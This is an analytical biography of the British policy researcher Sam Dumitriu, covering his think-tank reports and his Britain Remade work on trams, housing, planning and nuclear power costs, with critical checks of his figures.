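# Sam Dumitriu: career, publications and the route to AI infrastructure

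## Who is Sam Dumitriu, and what did he do before Britain Remade?

Sam Dumitriu is a British policy researcher and the head of policy at Britain Remade, a campaign group that wants Britain to build homes, transport links and power stations faster and more cheaply. The group argues for economic growth and has no party affiliation. Dumitriu develops its policy ideas, according to his profile from The Entrepreneurs Network. He previously worked at several Westminster think tanks, where he wrote mostly about tax, energy prices, immigration and start-ups.

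Dumitriu's current field overlaps with artificial intelligence (AI) on electricity and permission to build. Training and running AI systems takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. The chips sit in AI data centres, buildings that house, power and cool them. A large data centre needs a great deal of electricity, as well as consent from the planning system, the rules and bodies that decide what anyone may build in Britain. (For large infrastructure such as a power station, a minister gives consent.) So if Britain is slow to approve and build things, it will also be slow to host AI. Dumitriu came to this problem through his work on building, and his early career had almost nothing to do with AI.

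### Bright Blue and the Adam Smith Institute

Sam Dumitriu's professional biographies don't mention his education. The most junior post they list is communications and events officer at Bright Blue, a think tank for liberal conservatives, whose profile of him gives no dates for the job. He made his name as a researcher at the Adam Smith Institute, which is on the free-market right and argues for low taxes and privatisation. He was its head of projects by March 2017, when City AM, a London business newspaper, printed his advice to the chancellor under that title on the eve of the Budget. Much of the job was administrative, and his HuffPost profile lists the events programme and donor relations among his duties. According to the profile, he was also researching a paper on shifting tax from capital to consumption. People would pay less on what they save and invest and more on what they spend,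 with total tax unchanged.

He later became head of research, and the International Center for Law & Economics lists both posts in its short biography of him. The date of the promotion is less clear. City AM still described him as head of projects in July 2018, and he left for his next employer that same year.

His main publication at the Adam Smith Institute was *Capping Competition*, on household energy bills. Theresa May's government planned to cap standard variable tariffs, the default rates that customers pay if they never choose a deal. Part of the case for a cap was that the wide gap between those rates and the cheapest fixed tariffs suggested that suppliers faced too little competition. Dumitriu disputed this. *Capping Competition* says in its summary that large price differences between similar products are common in highly competitive markets. He proposed inviting the six biggest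 suppliers to sell 10% of their customers to a new entrant, an idea he took from the economist Stephen Littlechild, who would have forced them to sell.

In the Adam Smith Institute's *We'll pay an absolutely extortionate bill for energy caps*, Dumitriu argued that price caps do harm. Once a cap is in place, he said, customers stop switching, suppliers withdraw their best discounts, and prices bunch around the permitted maximum. People who used to shop around lose their bargains, and suppliers have less reason to undercut each other.

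That mechanism is coherent, and the point about price gaps is correct but limited. If such gaps occur in competitive markets, a gap can't show whether competition is weak or healthy. A household that never switches pays the higher rate either way, which was a large part of what worried supporters of the cap. Dumitriu had weaker support for his claim in an earlier comment, the Adam Smith Institute's *Theresa May's energy price cap will backfire*, that companies had raised prices by as much as 40% in anticipation of a cap. The timing is consistent with his explanation but doesn't show why a company raised its prices.

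### The Entrepreneurs Network

In 2018 Dumitriu joined The Entrepreneurs Network full-time and became its research director. The network is a think tank for founders and owners of fast-growing businesses. It is pro-business, favours skilled immigration and works with politicians of several parties. Dumitriu had already advised it informally and written a report called *Tax Reform* for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Entrepreneurship, a cross-party group of members of parliament, according to his fullest biography, a profile by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington.

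*Tax Reform* came out in July 2018. It examined whether the tax code does enough for entrepreneurs, whether they know about the reliefs open to them, and how heavy the paperwork is, according to *Boosting GB entrepreneurship starts with a better tax system* (2018) by Octopus Group, an investment firm that worked on the report. The most striking proposal was to change the Enterprise Investment Scheme, which gives tax relief to people who invest in small young companies but excludes the founder's close family under its "connected person" rule. The report proposed letting parents qualify so that they would put money into a child's business instead of property, according to Enterprise Nation's *Government urged to seize the day and back entrepreneurs*.

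More reports on finance and management followed. *Unlocking Growth* described how small firms can raise funds, from grants and government-backed Start-Up Loans to equity crowdfunding and peer-to-peer lending, and identified reforms to widen access. *Management Matters* (2019) reviewed the evidence that better-managed firms are more productive and examined ways to get more managers trained. Dumitriu and his colleague Aria Babu wrote *Funding to Flourish*, which defended the tax reliefs for investors in growing companies at a time when The Entrepreneurs Network considered the future of those reliefs uncertain.

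He also returned to Bright Blue, this time as an author. In *Energising enterprise*, Dumitriu (2022) argued that the business tax system needlessly discourages investment. In Bright Blue's press release, he said firms should be able to deduct the full cost of new investments from their corporate tax, and business rates, the tax on commercial property, should stop penalising people who improve their buildings. These proposals turned his earlier interest in taxing capital less into a practical programme, and are about as close as his early work comes to the subject of building things.

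### *Job Creators*

The most widely circulated report was *Job Creators*, which he wrote with Amelia Stewart in 2019. It found that although 14% of UK residents were born abroad, 49% of the country's fastest-growing businesses had at least one foreign-born co-founder. The network has repeated the study several times since.

In *Job Creators*, Dumitriu and Stewart started with the Top 100 list from the investment platform SyndicateRoom, which uses data from the research company Beauhurst to rank start-ups by how much their valuation grew between July 2015 and July 2018. The list excludes companies that had raised less than £25,000 in total, were worth less than £1 million in 2015, or had given away a majority stake in their last share sale before the period began. Dumitriu and Stewart also removed Blippar, which had ceased trading, and Workable, which was based in the United States. Of the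 remaining 98 companies, 48 had a foreign-born founder, which gives the 49% figure. Both of the companies they removed also had foreign-born founders, so removing them slightly lowered the percentage.

To find out where founders came from, the two researchers first contacted the companies by email and phone. If a company didn't reply, they looked up the founders' nationality at Companies House, the official register of firms. They then checked press reports and company websites for any founders still unresolved. The second step is the weak one, because the report defines an immigrant as someone born outside the UK, and nationality doesn't establish where someone was born. The register lists a founder born in India who later took British citizenship as British, and a French citizen born in London as French. The last step will have caught some of these cases, and I see no reason to expect the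 rest to cause a large error in either direction.

The comparison between 49% and 14% is more of a problem, because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of people. A company counts as immigrant-founded if any of its founders came from abroad, so companies with more founders are more likely to count. If founders were drawn at random from a population that is 14% foreign-born, a company with two founders would have a 26% chance of including an immigrant, and one with three founders a 36% chance. The real figure of 49% is still well above that, so immigrants are over-represented, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

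Counting founders is a fairer test than counting companies, and the 2025 edition gives both figures. Ives and Salter, the network's research director and its founder, found that 54 of 100 companies had at least one foreign-born founder. Of the 219 founders, 91 (42%) were foreign-born, compared with roughly 16% of residents. This comparison still slightly overstates the difference, because the resident population includes children and pensioners, who rarely start technology companies.

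*Migrant entrepreneurship, high-growth firms and cities*, an academic paper by Kemeny, Nathan and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a far larger sample of more than 12,000 UK companies and 15,000 founders. Migrants were substantially over-represented among the founders of firms with high growth potential. Migrant founders had more human capital (roughly, education and skills) than UK-born founders, but less experience of running businesses. Firms with mixed teams of migrants and natives grew faster than those with all-UK teams, while firms with all-migrant teams had a weaker advantage.

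Dumitriu and Stewart wanted the government to let international students stay and work for two years after graduating, as they could before 2012. They also wanted it to make the investor visa easier to get for people backing British start-ups, and to make sure the new visas for founders worked properly. Their data only loosely support these proposals. The 49% covers everyone from abroad, however they came to Britain. For example, the Dutch co-founder of SuperAwesome came under European free movement, and the Canadian co-founder of Overleaf qualified for an ancestry visa. The figure also doesn't show what would have happened without them. Some British co-founders would have found another partner, while some companies would never have existed.

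The report also cites American research in which more than half of the foreign-born founders of technology and engineering firms had first come to study, which supports the case for a student route. But immigrant founders in that research typically started their first company after thirteen years in the country. A two-year visa might well be the first step on that path, but its effect would take a decade or more to show up in a list of fast-growing firms. Ives and Salter acknowledge that their analysis cannot show how many of their founders the newer immigration rules would have kept out, which is the figure a minister would most need when choosing between visa rules.

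In September 2019 the government announced that it would bring back the post-study visa, and Dumitriu welcomed the decision in City AM. It is unclear how much *Job Creators* influenced the decision. Jo Johnson, the former universities minister who wrote one of the paper's forewords, was already working with other MPs to restore the visa.

In later editions, the share fell to 39% in 2023, stayed there in 2024 and jumped to 54% in 2025, according to The Entrepreneurs Network. Each list has only a hundred companies, so much of that variation could be chance, and it would be a mistake to read too much into one year's figure. The share was again 54% in the 2026 edition, which the network published on 14 October 2026. Dumitriu had left by then, and his part in the series is the 2019 report.

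He wrote about visas again in *True Potential*, with Jason Sockin. The High Potential Individual visa lets graduates of certain leading foreign universities move to Britain without a job offer. *True Potential* proposed choosing the universities by their graduates' earnings, using data from the jobs website Glassdoor. A university would qualify if its graduates earned more than those of the median university already on the list. This would open the visa to graduates of about 100 universities in 13 countries.

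### *Tomorrow's Entrepreneurs*

*Tomorrow's Entrepreneurs* (Dumitriu and Babu, 2022), published in October 2022, used a poll of 1,010 business owners, directors and self-employed people that Stack Data Strategy carried out that summer. Half the respondents were aged 18 to 35, so that younger and older people could be compared. In the younger group, 39% said their business existed mainly to solve a social or environmental problem, against 18% of the older group. Younger respondents were also more willing to pay extra for a supplier that did some good (51% against 36%).

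Dumitriu and Babu concluded that young entrepreneurs are more altruistic than the previous generation. A single survey can't establish that, because today's fifty-year-olds may have given the same answers at twenty-five, and people may describe their motives more generously when a business is new.

A fifth of the young entrepreneurs had gone to private school, compared with 6.5% of the public, and they were more likely than older owners to have raised money from family and friends. These findings raise a concern about the 2018 proposal to give parents tax relief for investing in their children's companies, which would most help people whose parents have money to invest. The 2022 recommendations would do more for people without family money. They were to revive the Enterprise Allowance Scheme, which would give young people some income while they start a business, and to offer more help with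 finding mentors and investors.

### Technology policy, and the absence of AI

Dumitriu's writing on technology in these years mostly defended internet companies and their users against new rules. In July 2018 he argued in City AM that the European Union's copyright reform would "break the internet". He thought that making platforms build complex and expensive systems to filter out copyrighted material would be bad for competition, innovation and free speech. Competition could suffer because a cost that a large company can absorb may be enough to stop a small rival. In another City AM article he warned that a crackdown on technology mergers would deter British entrepreneurs, who often hope to sell to a larger company.

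In July 2021 he and Benedict Macon-Cooney published "The UK's Science and Technology Imperative" with Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers worldwide. They argued that faster innovation is key to Britain's prosperity and its standing abroad. ITIF also lists a discussion on 29 June 2022 among his events. It covered the Online Safety Bill, a plan to make platforms responsible for harmful content, and how the bill would affect encryption and anonymity online.

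AI appears in his early work only as a line of business, and none of these pieces has AI policy as its stated subject. The *Job Creators* list includes BenevolentAI and Cydar, which uses computer vision to guide surgeons. The report's recommendations for helping such firms were all about visas.

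## What has he argued about housing, transport and planning at Britain Remade?

Dumitriu's focus shifted from start-ups to housing, transport and planning when Britain Remade launched in 2022. The blog post *Launch of growth coalition Britain Remade* names him as one of three founders, with Sam Richards, a former special adviser at 10 Downing Street, and Jeremy Driver, a grassroots campaigner. They aimed to connect politicians with members of the public who want improvements such as dependable local transport.

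The group commissions polls, holds online briefings and campaigns on social media for specific changes in the law. In June 2025, for example, Britain Remade (2025) called for "estate renewal passports", which would give automatic planning permission to redevelopment plans that residents support. It cited the Aberfeldy Estate in London, where planners rejected a scheme to replace 330 post-war homes with 1,600 new ones, even though 93% of residents backed it.

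The group's funding is contentious. Bella Caledonia's *American Billionaires Behind Efforts to Strip Nature Protections* (2026), a hostile article in a Scottish online magazine, alleges that Britain Remade is a campaign vehicle for an international lobbying firm, has taken millions from very rich people, and never discloses the essential details of its funding. It lists one grant directly relevant to Dumitriu's field, $67,000 in June 2025 for a "nuclear cost reduction project", from an organisation it describes as funded by American billionaires. The funding doesn't settle whether his figures are right, but it matters for a group that presents itself as a grassroots campaign.

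Dumitriu also writes *Notes on Growth*, a free newsletter on "markets, tech and policy", according to the newsletter directory Reletter. He can make longer policy arguments there than in a newspaper column. Before the May 2024 London mayoral election, he published a longer work there in sections.

### Why British trams cost so much

His main work on transport is *Back on Track* (Dumitriu, Hopkinson and colleagues, 2024), a report with Create Streets, an urban design organisation. It examines why France builds trams and Britain mostly doesn't. Twenty-one French cities have built a tramway this century, and every French urban area with more than 150,000 people now has a tram or a metro. Thirty British towns and cities of that size have neither.

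Their main answer is cost. They compiled a database of 100 tram projects in 18 countries and adjusted the costs for inflation. A mile of new line cost £87 million in Britain, compared with an average of £42 million in the rest of Europe. It cost £24 million in Germany and £47 million in France. Only Canada, Ireland and Australia were more expensive.

A few short, expensive extensions can't distort the British figure much, because it is the total bill (£6.15 billion) divided by the total length (71 miles). The comparison with other countries is less reliable, because the database has every completed British project with reliable figures but only selected projects from abroad. Costs also vary widely within Britain. Under the same national rules, Manchester's airport line cost £57 million a mile and its second route across the city centre cost £252 million a mile. Nottingham's first phase cost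 £38 million a mile, which is below the European average. Part of the gap may therefore reflect where British cities have been building, although continental trams run through city centres too.

France's lines cost about twice as much as Germany's, so France is a useful model for funding transport rather than for building it cheaply. French cities charge employers with eleven or more staff a payroll tax of up to 2.85% and must spend the proceeds on public transport. Dumitriu and colleagues would let English mayors add a penny to employers' national insurance on similar terms, if voters agreed in a local referendum.

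### Pipes, cables and Coventry

British tram projects usually dig up the road and move nearly every pipe and cable underneath before laying any track. Dumitriu and colleagues trace this to a code of practice, now over thirty years old, that makes moving everything the default. This is meant to let utility companies make repairs later without stopping the trams.

A tram's promoter pays 92.5% of the cost of moving the pipes, while the utility company pays 7.5% and gets new equipment in place of old. A company that leaves its pipes where they are may also have to compensate the tram operator if it needs to dig them up later. Utility companies therefore have little reason to be selective about which pipes to move. In France, private utilities pay for their own diversions. Moving utilities for 16 miles of tramway in Lyon cost €34 million, of which the electricity, gas and telecoms companies paid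 €23 million.

Moving utilities can take up to a third of construction costs, or £29 million of the £87 million a mile that British projects cost. The gap with the rest of Europe is £45 million a mile, so British projects would still cost well over the European average even if they moved no utilities. Moving utilities is a large part of the problem, but slow approvals, one-off designs and teams that disband after each project have to account for the rest.

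Dumitriu and colleagues propose leaving telecoms, electricity cables and plastic pipes in place unless they physically obstruct the track, and replacing old metal pipes. When a repair closed the line, trams would stop on either side and passengers would walk between them. One engineer told them that projects spend £15–20 million to avoid a repair that happens once a decade. Utility companies, however, want quick access when a main bursts, and the industry regards manholes close to the tracks as more dangerous for workers. Making the companies pay a larger share of the cost would also push some of it onto household bills, and would save money overall only to the extent that they then moved fewer pipes.

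Coventry has tried to avoid the problem by digging less. Its experimental "very light rail" disturbs fewer pipes because it needs a trackbed of only 300mm, compared with the 600mm of concrete under the West Midlands Metro. The slab is also easier to lift into place and keeps its strength when builders leave gaps for manholes, according to Coventry City Council's *Coventry Very Light Rail*. The council laid its first track in the city in just over eight weeks. It aims to install track for about £10 million per kilometre, or £16 million a mile, which isn't comparable with the £87 million for whole projects. Coventry has no commercial route yet. Its next step is an 800-metre stretch in live traffic, which will be a much better test of whether the thin slab lasts.

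### Who should approve a tram line

A new tramway needs the transport secretary to sign an order under the Transport and Works Act 1992. Birmingham applied for a 1.05-mile extension in October 2016, with at least 5,718 pages of documents, and got its order in January 2020. Dumitriu and colleagues expected the extension to take 13 years from first plans to first passengers, whereas Dijon planned and built 12 miles of tramway in about four years.

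They want regional mayors to approve tram lines instead, and would drop the environmental statement where a tram runs on existing roads or through built-up areas. A local politician is well placed to weigh the consequences because passengers and taxpayers in the region bear most of them. The weakness is that a mayor would often be judging a scheme he or she had promoted. An order can authorise the compulsory purchase of property and protect the tramway from lawsuits over noise, so someone about to lose a home might reasonably want the decision made by a person with less at stake. Local approval also works best alongside local funding, because a mayor who can approve a line but sends the bill to the Treasury has no more reason than before to choose plain stations.

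Dumitriu makes a similar complaint about railways. In the Spectator, he asked why replacing a railway bridge over Botley Road in Oxford had cost £237 million, when the plan had been to spend £161 million on the whole scheme, including a platform and station entrance that are still unfinished. He contrasted it with Brunel's Clifton Suspension Bridge, which cost just over £100 million in today's money. The overrun is a stronger point than the comparison, because Brunel didn't have to work around a busy railway.

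### Will Labour build 1.5 million homes?

Dumitriu wrote in the Spectator in 2026 that England has far fewer homes per person than the rest of western Europe and would need 5.9 million more to catch up. Labour promised about a quarter of that, 1.5 million, during this parliament, and he put the likely shortfall at 500,000.

The target requires roughly 300,000 homes a year for five years, and the actual rate is closer to 200,000, as the architect Phil Cooper noted in Place North West. Planning applications reveal a shortfall earlier than completions do, because builders need permission before they can start. A forecaster can estimate future completions by taking the number of homes in new applications, subtracting those that councils refuse or builders abandon, and allowing a few years for construction. Cooper reported that applications were at less than half the level the target needs. Builders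 can use permissions they already hold for a while, so completions won't fall as far or as fast as applications.

In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, expected 1.49 million additional homes by 2029–30, according to The Intermediary's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025). That count covers six financial years and the whole UK, while the government's promise covers one parliament and only England. Without the final year, the total is about 1.19 million. Cooper cited a later official forecast of around 1 million for the UK, which would put England more than 500,000 short. Dumitriu's number looks, if anything, slightly favourable to the government.

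His remedy is to permit more building. He supports new towns at Enfield, on the northern edge of London, and at Tempsford in Bedfordshire, where the planned East West Rail line would meet the main line from London to Edinburgh.

But builders also submit fewer applications when they doubt they can sell the homes, so low application numbers don't by themselves prove that planning is the obstacle. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Getting homes built* describes weak demand for private housebuilding as a core feature of the slump, and attributes it partly to higher mortgage rates and the end of Help to Buy, a government loan scheme for people buying new homes.

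### The argument against Your First Home

In September 2026 Andy Burnham's government announced Your First Home, a successor to Help to Buy. A first-time buyer would put down 2.5% of the price of a new-build home, and the government would lend another 20%. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *New first-time buyer scheme to be confirmed at Budget* (2026) argued that many people can't save a deposit and that housebuilders need a stimulus while costs are rising. Dumitriu called the scheme a bad idea. He argued that it subsidises demand when the problem is supply, and that even a slight drop in prices could push a buyer who owns so little of a home into negative equity (owing more than the home is worth).

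His second point holds up when checked, with one qualification. Borrowers normally repay the government a share of the home's value, so the government absorbs a fifth of any loss. On a £300,000 home, the buyer puts in £7,500 and borrows £232,500 from a bank and £60,000 from the government. If the price falls by 3.1% before the buyer has repaid any of the mortgage, selling the home pays off both loans and leaves the buyer with nothing. With a 5% deposit and no government loan, the price would have to fall by 5% for that to happen.

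The Budget in October gave the scheme £4.7 billion over five years to support about 70,000 households and 20,000 new homes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Budget Adds £1.5 Billion for Social Housing* (2026). If builders wouldn't otherwise have built those 20,000 homes, about 50,000 buyers will get help with homes that would have been built anyway. Similarly, the Resolution Foundation (2026), a think tank on living standards, estimated that 270,000 families who rent privately could use the scheme, but that 55% of them could already buy an average first home without it.

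The best evidence for the government is its own evaluation of Help to Buy, which called the scheme "very high value for money". The Liberal Democrat MP Gideon Amos (2026), in *‘Your First Home’*, reported that the evaluation credited the scheme with £25.1 billion of social value for a net cost of £3.6 billion. Amos objected that the entire benefit comes from rising land values, and asked who gains from that. Landowners gain first. But land becomes more valuable partly because people want the homes on it, so the social value figure isn't meaningless, and Dumitriu's claim that supply is the root problem doesn't rule out a demand subsidy that gets some extra homes built. Judging by the 20,000 figure, the number of extra homes would be small for the money.

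### The Planning and Infrastructure Act

Labour's main attempt to speed up building, the Planning and Infrastructure Bill, became law in December 2025. Until then, developers of power stations and other very large projects had to consult local people, landowners and public bodies before applying for consent. Dumitriu supported ending that duty, and in the Spectator he gave the example of the Sizewell C nuclear power station, which went through seven public consultations between 2014 and 2022.

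People who defend early consultation reply that a design is cheapest to change before the developer has settled it. Objections that nobody heard at the start can come up later, in the formal examination or in court. Sizewell is also weaker evidence against the law than it sounds, because the law never set a number of rounds, so the developer's own caution must explain some of the seven. The Act abolished the duty to consult, but developers can still choose to do so, and the public can still object once an application is in.

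Dumitriu was less happy with how the bill's nature provisions changed. The original plan let developers pay a levy to Natural England, the government's nature adviser, instead of arranging separate protection at each site. Natural England would then restore a habitat or species across a wide area. Nature groups feared that developers could pay to destroy irreplaceable habitats, and that the damage would be immediate while the restoration might fail. In July 2025 ministers amended the bill to require stronger assurance that the gains would outweigh the harm. Dumitriu criticised the amendments, but the levy became law with the stronger safeguards.

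Each extra proof required makes a restoration plan slower to prepare, and a plan that takes years is of little use to someone waiting to build. Without such proof, though, a developer could pay for an improvement that never happens. Bella Caledonia credits Britain Remade with influence over the government's nature protection policy, but on these amendments ministers moved away from what Dumitriu wanted.

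### Allies on the left and right

Dumitriu publishes mostly in right-leaning outlets such as the Spectator and City AM, yet many of his proposals appeal to people on the left. Britain Remade has produced a joint report with Community, a trade union with roots in the steel industry. The Campaign for Better Transport, which lobbies for public transport, also wants mayors to approve trams and wants utility companies to pay a fairer share. In *To grow the economy we need more trams, and fewer kebabs*, the Labour MP Chris Curtis complains about the same 600mm of concrete in the West Midlands. *Back on Track* quotes Keir Starmer in support of handing power to local leaders, and Andy Street, the former Conservative mayor of the West Midlands, on the "begging bowl culture" of asking the Treasury for money.

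## Why does he say British nuclear power costs so much, and what do critics answer?

Dumitriu argues that Britain pays far more than other countries for much the same nuclear power, a complaint he also makes about trams. He made the case at length to the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee on 17 December 2025, in a session transcribed as *Revisiting the nuclear road map* (2025). Fiona Rayment, the president of the Nuclear Institute, gave evidence beside him and broadly agreed. Stephen Thomas, a retired professor of energy policy, and Doug Parr, the policy director of Greenpeace UK, did not.

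Britain last completed a nuclear power station, Sizewell B, in 1995. The French company EDF is now building Hinkley Point C in Somerset, with two reactors of a design called the EPR. Sizewell C in Suffolk will largely copy it.

### Is it really six times the Korean cost?

Dumitriu told the committee that a new British plant costs about six times as much per kilowatt as a South Korean one. He also said that a plant costs £38–40 billion in Britain and about £9 billion in South Korea. These totals don't produce the sixfold figure, because £38–40 billion is only 4.2 to 4.4 times £9 billion.

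Adjusting for size makes the gap smaller. Britain Remade puts Hinkley at £46 billion, or £14,100 per kilowatt, which implies a capacity of about 3.26 gigawatts (GW). At that capacity, a copy costing £38–40 billion would come to £11,700–12,300 per kilowatt. South Korea's current reactors produce about 1.4 GW each, so a pair for £9 billion would cost £3,200 per kilowatt. The British copy would cost a little under four times as much per kilowatt.

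The sixfold figure seems to come from a different comparison, between Hinkley, the most expensive plant in the world, and a single cheap Korean plant, Shin Wolsong. In *Is Britain finally going nuclear?*, a Spectator article, Dumitriu found that Shin Wolsong had cost one-sixth as much per megawatt as Hinkley. Britain Remade's own earlier figures, reported by Utility Week, were £9.42 million per megawatt in Britain and £2.24 million in South Korea, a ratio of about four. The essay *Foundations* gives a range of four to six times, and says Hinkley costs four times as much as the plants South Korea has agreed to build in Czechia. The Czech price is probably the most useful for Britain, because it is what a foreign customer pays.

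The European comparison is better, since the design is the same. Britain Remade found that France built its EPR for 27% less per kilowatt than Hinkley and Finland for 53% less. In the Spectator, however, Dumitriu said Hinkley would cost 80% more than the French plant, Flamanville 3, whereas a 27% discount implies 37% more, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The blog Renew Extra Weekly recounts that Flamanville's early concrete was too wet, its steel reinforcement didn't match the blueprints, and welders had to redo defective seams. Flamanville still cost less than Hinkley, which suggests that something about building in Britain adds cost.

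### How rules raise costs indirectly

The best-known example of an expensive rule is the "fish disco", a set of underwater speakers meant to keep fish away from Hinkley's cooling pipes. Dumitriu told the committee that EDF would spend about £50 million on it, which is about 0.1% of Hinkley's cost. All three of the plant's fish protections together cost £700 million, or 1.5%. Dumitriu accepts that these shares are small, and said that such items are not why British plants cost so much. He thinks regulation raises costs mainly by keeping developers from doing the things that make other industries cheaper.

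The main way to cut costs is fleet building, which means building the same reactor design many times. Crews make fewer mistakes on the second plant and can reuse the drawings and tools from the first. But if a regulator changes the design, or a site needs its own special equipment, the next plant is partly a new product. Innovation also suffers because engineers must get cheaper methods approved, and many savings are too small to justify the wait. Suppliers won't train workers or expand factories for projects that a lawsuit may delay. Investors face the risk that a minister will refuse a plant at the last moment or that someone will challenge its approval in court.

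Projects also need further permits after planning approval. Dumitriu said he'd been told that one of the two EDF projects had cut the number it needed from over 200 to 160, many of them from different bodies with different standards. He blames the regulators' incentives, saying they try to minimise the risk of something going wrong but don't share in the benefits when a project goes right.

In his earlier essay *How red tape holds back nuclear power*, Dumitriu wrote that the regulator insisted on 7,000 changes to the original design, and that Hinkley will use 25% more concrete and 35% more steel than other EPRs. That much extra material can't by itself make a plant cost twice as much as Finland's, so if regulation is the cause, most of its effect must be indirect, as he says.

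He addressed the same question in a September 2025 essay, "How bad regulations make infrastructure expensive". Salisbury CND's *Hinkley Point C nuclear power station* (2025) reproduces the opening, in which Hinkley overtakes Vogtle in the United States as the world's most expensive nuclear plant. At Vogtle, regulators demanded major design changes very late, builders had to redo structural work, and Westinghouse, the designer and first project manager, filed for bankruptcy. Regulators were directly responsible for only the first of these problems. At the hearing, Dumitriu said much less about bad management until the chair put it to him that with the right regulation everything would apparently "go swimmingly". He then agreed that the state has lost much of its expertise in running projects and has limited ability to scrutinise the firms it hires instead.

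### Delays, broken promises and the limits of repetition

Thomas answered with the timeline of Sizewell C. EDF committed to the project in 2016 but decided in 2018 that it couldn't go ahead. Passing a law for a new funding model took four years, and finding investors took another three. "Where was planning and regulation in those delays?" he asked. Dumitriu had no direct reply. He could argue that investors hesitated because regulation had made British plants so expensive and risky, but how much of the expense is due to regulation is the point in dispute.

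Thomas also distrusts promises about new nuclear power. Margaret Thatcher's government planned ten reactors and built one. In 2008 the government expected an EPR reactor to cost £2 billion, or £3 billion in today's money, but each of Hinkley's costs about eight times that. According to *Britain wants to make nuclear power plants cheaper to build* (2024), Gordon Brown wanted eight new reactors running by 2023, but none was. Dumitriu replied that Britain overpays for railways and trams too, and nobody treats that as an argument against them. This is a fair point, but a government choosing between sources of electricity still has to compare them at the prices Britain pays.

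Sizewell C will test whether repeating a design reduces costs. Rayment said that Hinkley's second reactor was taking about 30% less time than its first, and the committee had heard that Sizewell C should cost around 20% less than Hinkley. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, expects the plant to start producing electricity in 2038 (*Sizewell C*, 2026). Traders Union's *UK nuclear project Sizewell C to cost consumers more for power* gives the watchdog's range for construction costs as £38–48 billion. The bottom of that range would save 17% on Hinkley's £46 billion, while the top would save nothing. The power may also cost more (£131–155 per megawatt-hour, against £129 from Hinkley), since its price depends on investors' terms as well as construction costs.

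Those terms were another point of dispute. Under Hinkley's contract EDF carries the construction risk, whereas customers pay for Sizewell C through their bills while it is being built and share the risk of overruns. Thomas warned that after 18 years the surcharge would be 18 times its first-year level. The watchdog's figures show a much smaller rise, from £4 per household in 2025–26 to a peak of £19–21 a year. Dumitriu was closer to those figures when he said the scheme would raise bills, though not by much compared with other coming costs.

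Parr doubted that repetition could cut the cost of reactors as it had for solar panels. Factories make solar panels in vast numbers and have doubled their output every few years, whereas Rolls-Royce plans three small modular reactors (SMRs) at Wylfa on Anglesey. SMRs are smaller than conventional reactors and largely factory-made. A rough calculation supports him. Building two reactors at Sizewell after Hinkley's two is one doubling. If that doubling and every later one saved 20%, closing a fourfold cost gap with South Korea would take about six doublings, or more than a hundred reactors. Building fleets can make British plants cheaper, but the lack of them can't explain the whole difference.

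Dumitriu acknowledged in the Spectator that nuclear power has shown "negative learning" worldwide, with plants getting more expensive as the industry builds more of them. He blames a safety principle called ALARP, under which risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". He says designers can avoid a safety upgrade only by showing that it costs ten times more than it is worth, so any saving in construction becomes an opportunity to add more safety. A reader of *How red tape holds back nuclear power* objected that ALARP applies to ordinary workplaces too, and that nuclear plants face stricter measures because the risks to the public are higher. The reader is right about the law, but Dumitriu's stronger argument is that regulators should value a given reduction in harm equally in every industry.

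### The *Policy Playbook for Cheaper Nuclear*

Britain Remade published its proposals in September 2025 as the *Policy Playbook for Cheaper Nuclear*, and Dumitriu posted his speech on it in his newsletter. The playbook mainly proposes that British regulators should accept the safety analyses of trusted foreign regulators by default, even if those regulators don't accept British ones. British regulators could ask for design changes only where there was a clear, evidence-based need.

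An article on ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative Party supporters, illustrates this with the reactor that GE-Hitachi wanted to build at Wylfa. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) required bulky filters on every heating and ventilation duct. The filters would have cut the public's exposure to radiation by 0.0001 millisieverts, about as much as from eating a banana. That is 1/27,000 of what the average Briton receives from natural sources in a year. Dumitriu used the same example at the hearing and said that other countries hadn't required the filters.

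If the dose figure is right, the filters would have had almost no benefit in normal operation. Judging whether they were poor value would also require knowing their price and how much difference they would make in an accident. Dumitriu told the committee that the project failed because it lacked finance and ran into planning problems, including its effect on Arctic terns, so the filters alone did not stop it.

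The precedent for recognising foreign approvals is in medicine, where Britain agreed after Brexit to rely on the judgement of American and European drug regulators so that patients wouldn't have to wait for new treatments. The comparison works for a reactor's design but much less well for its site, because a pill is the same everywhere, while each power station has its own ground, cooling water and neighbours. The savings would also be limited. Accepting the French version of the EPR unchanged could, by itself, at best have brought Britain's price down to roughly the French one, which is still several times South Korea's.

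Dumitriu had proposed a smaller reform in *How red tape holds back nuclear power*. Since 2004, anyone introducing a new practice that exposes people to radiation has had to show that its benefits outweigh the harm. Hospitals don't need a separate decision for each model of X-ray machine, but officials treat every new reactor design as a new practice, and a decision can take over two years. He wanted the environment secretary to declare most modern reactors an existing practice. This would remove a duplicate check without lowering safety standards, since other stages of approval already weigh a design's costs and benefits.

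### Eight plants or fifteen?

Britain Remade also modelled how much new nuclear power would be worth building at different prices. Official forecasts assume that by 2040 solar costs will fall by 27% and wind costs by 6%, but the group pointed to recent data in which solar prices were flat and wind was getting more expensive. If renewables cost 30% more than the baseline, the cheapest plan would include eight new plants at French prices, saving £7.6 billion over 25 years. At Korean prices, it would include fifteen and save £21 billion.

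Those savings come to about £11 and £30 a year per household, across roughly 28 million households. Even if each plant had only one reactor of Hinkley's size, eight plants at French prices would cost about £134 billion, and an overrun of 6% would cancel the saving in the French case. But reactors run for much longer than 25 years, so some of the benefit comes later.

Renew Extra Weekly objected that the result rests on many assumptions about costs, demand and markets. It also pointed out that South Korea's state nuclear company can't bid for British projects under the agreement that settled its intellectual property dispute with Westinghouse. This is a serious problem for the more attractive scenario, because Britain would have to reach Korean prices without that company.

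### Does Britain need nuclear power anyway?

Thomas disputed the usual case for nuclear power, which is that it supplies "baseload", the minimum demand on the grid. He put this at perhaps 20 GW, on a summer night, and said it doesn't follow that Britain needs power stations that run all the time. A factory can operate 24 hours a day without any worker doing a 24-hour shift. In his view, the grid needs flexibility, from batteries and from customers who use less when supply is tight.

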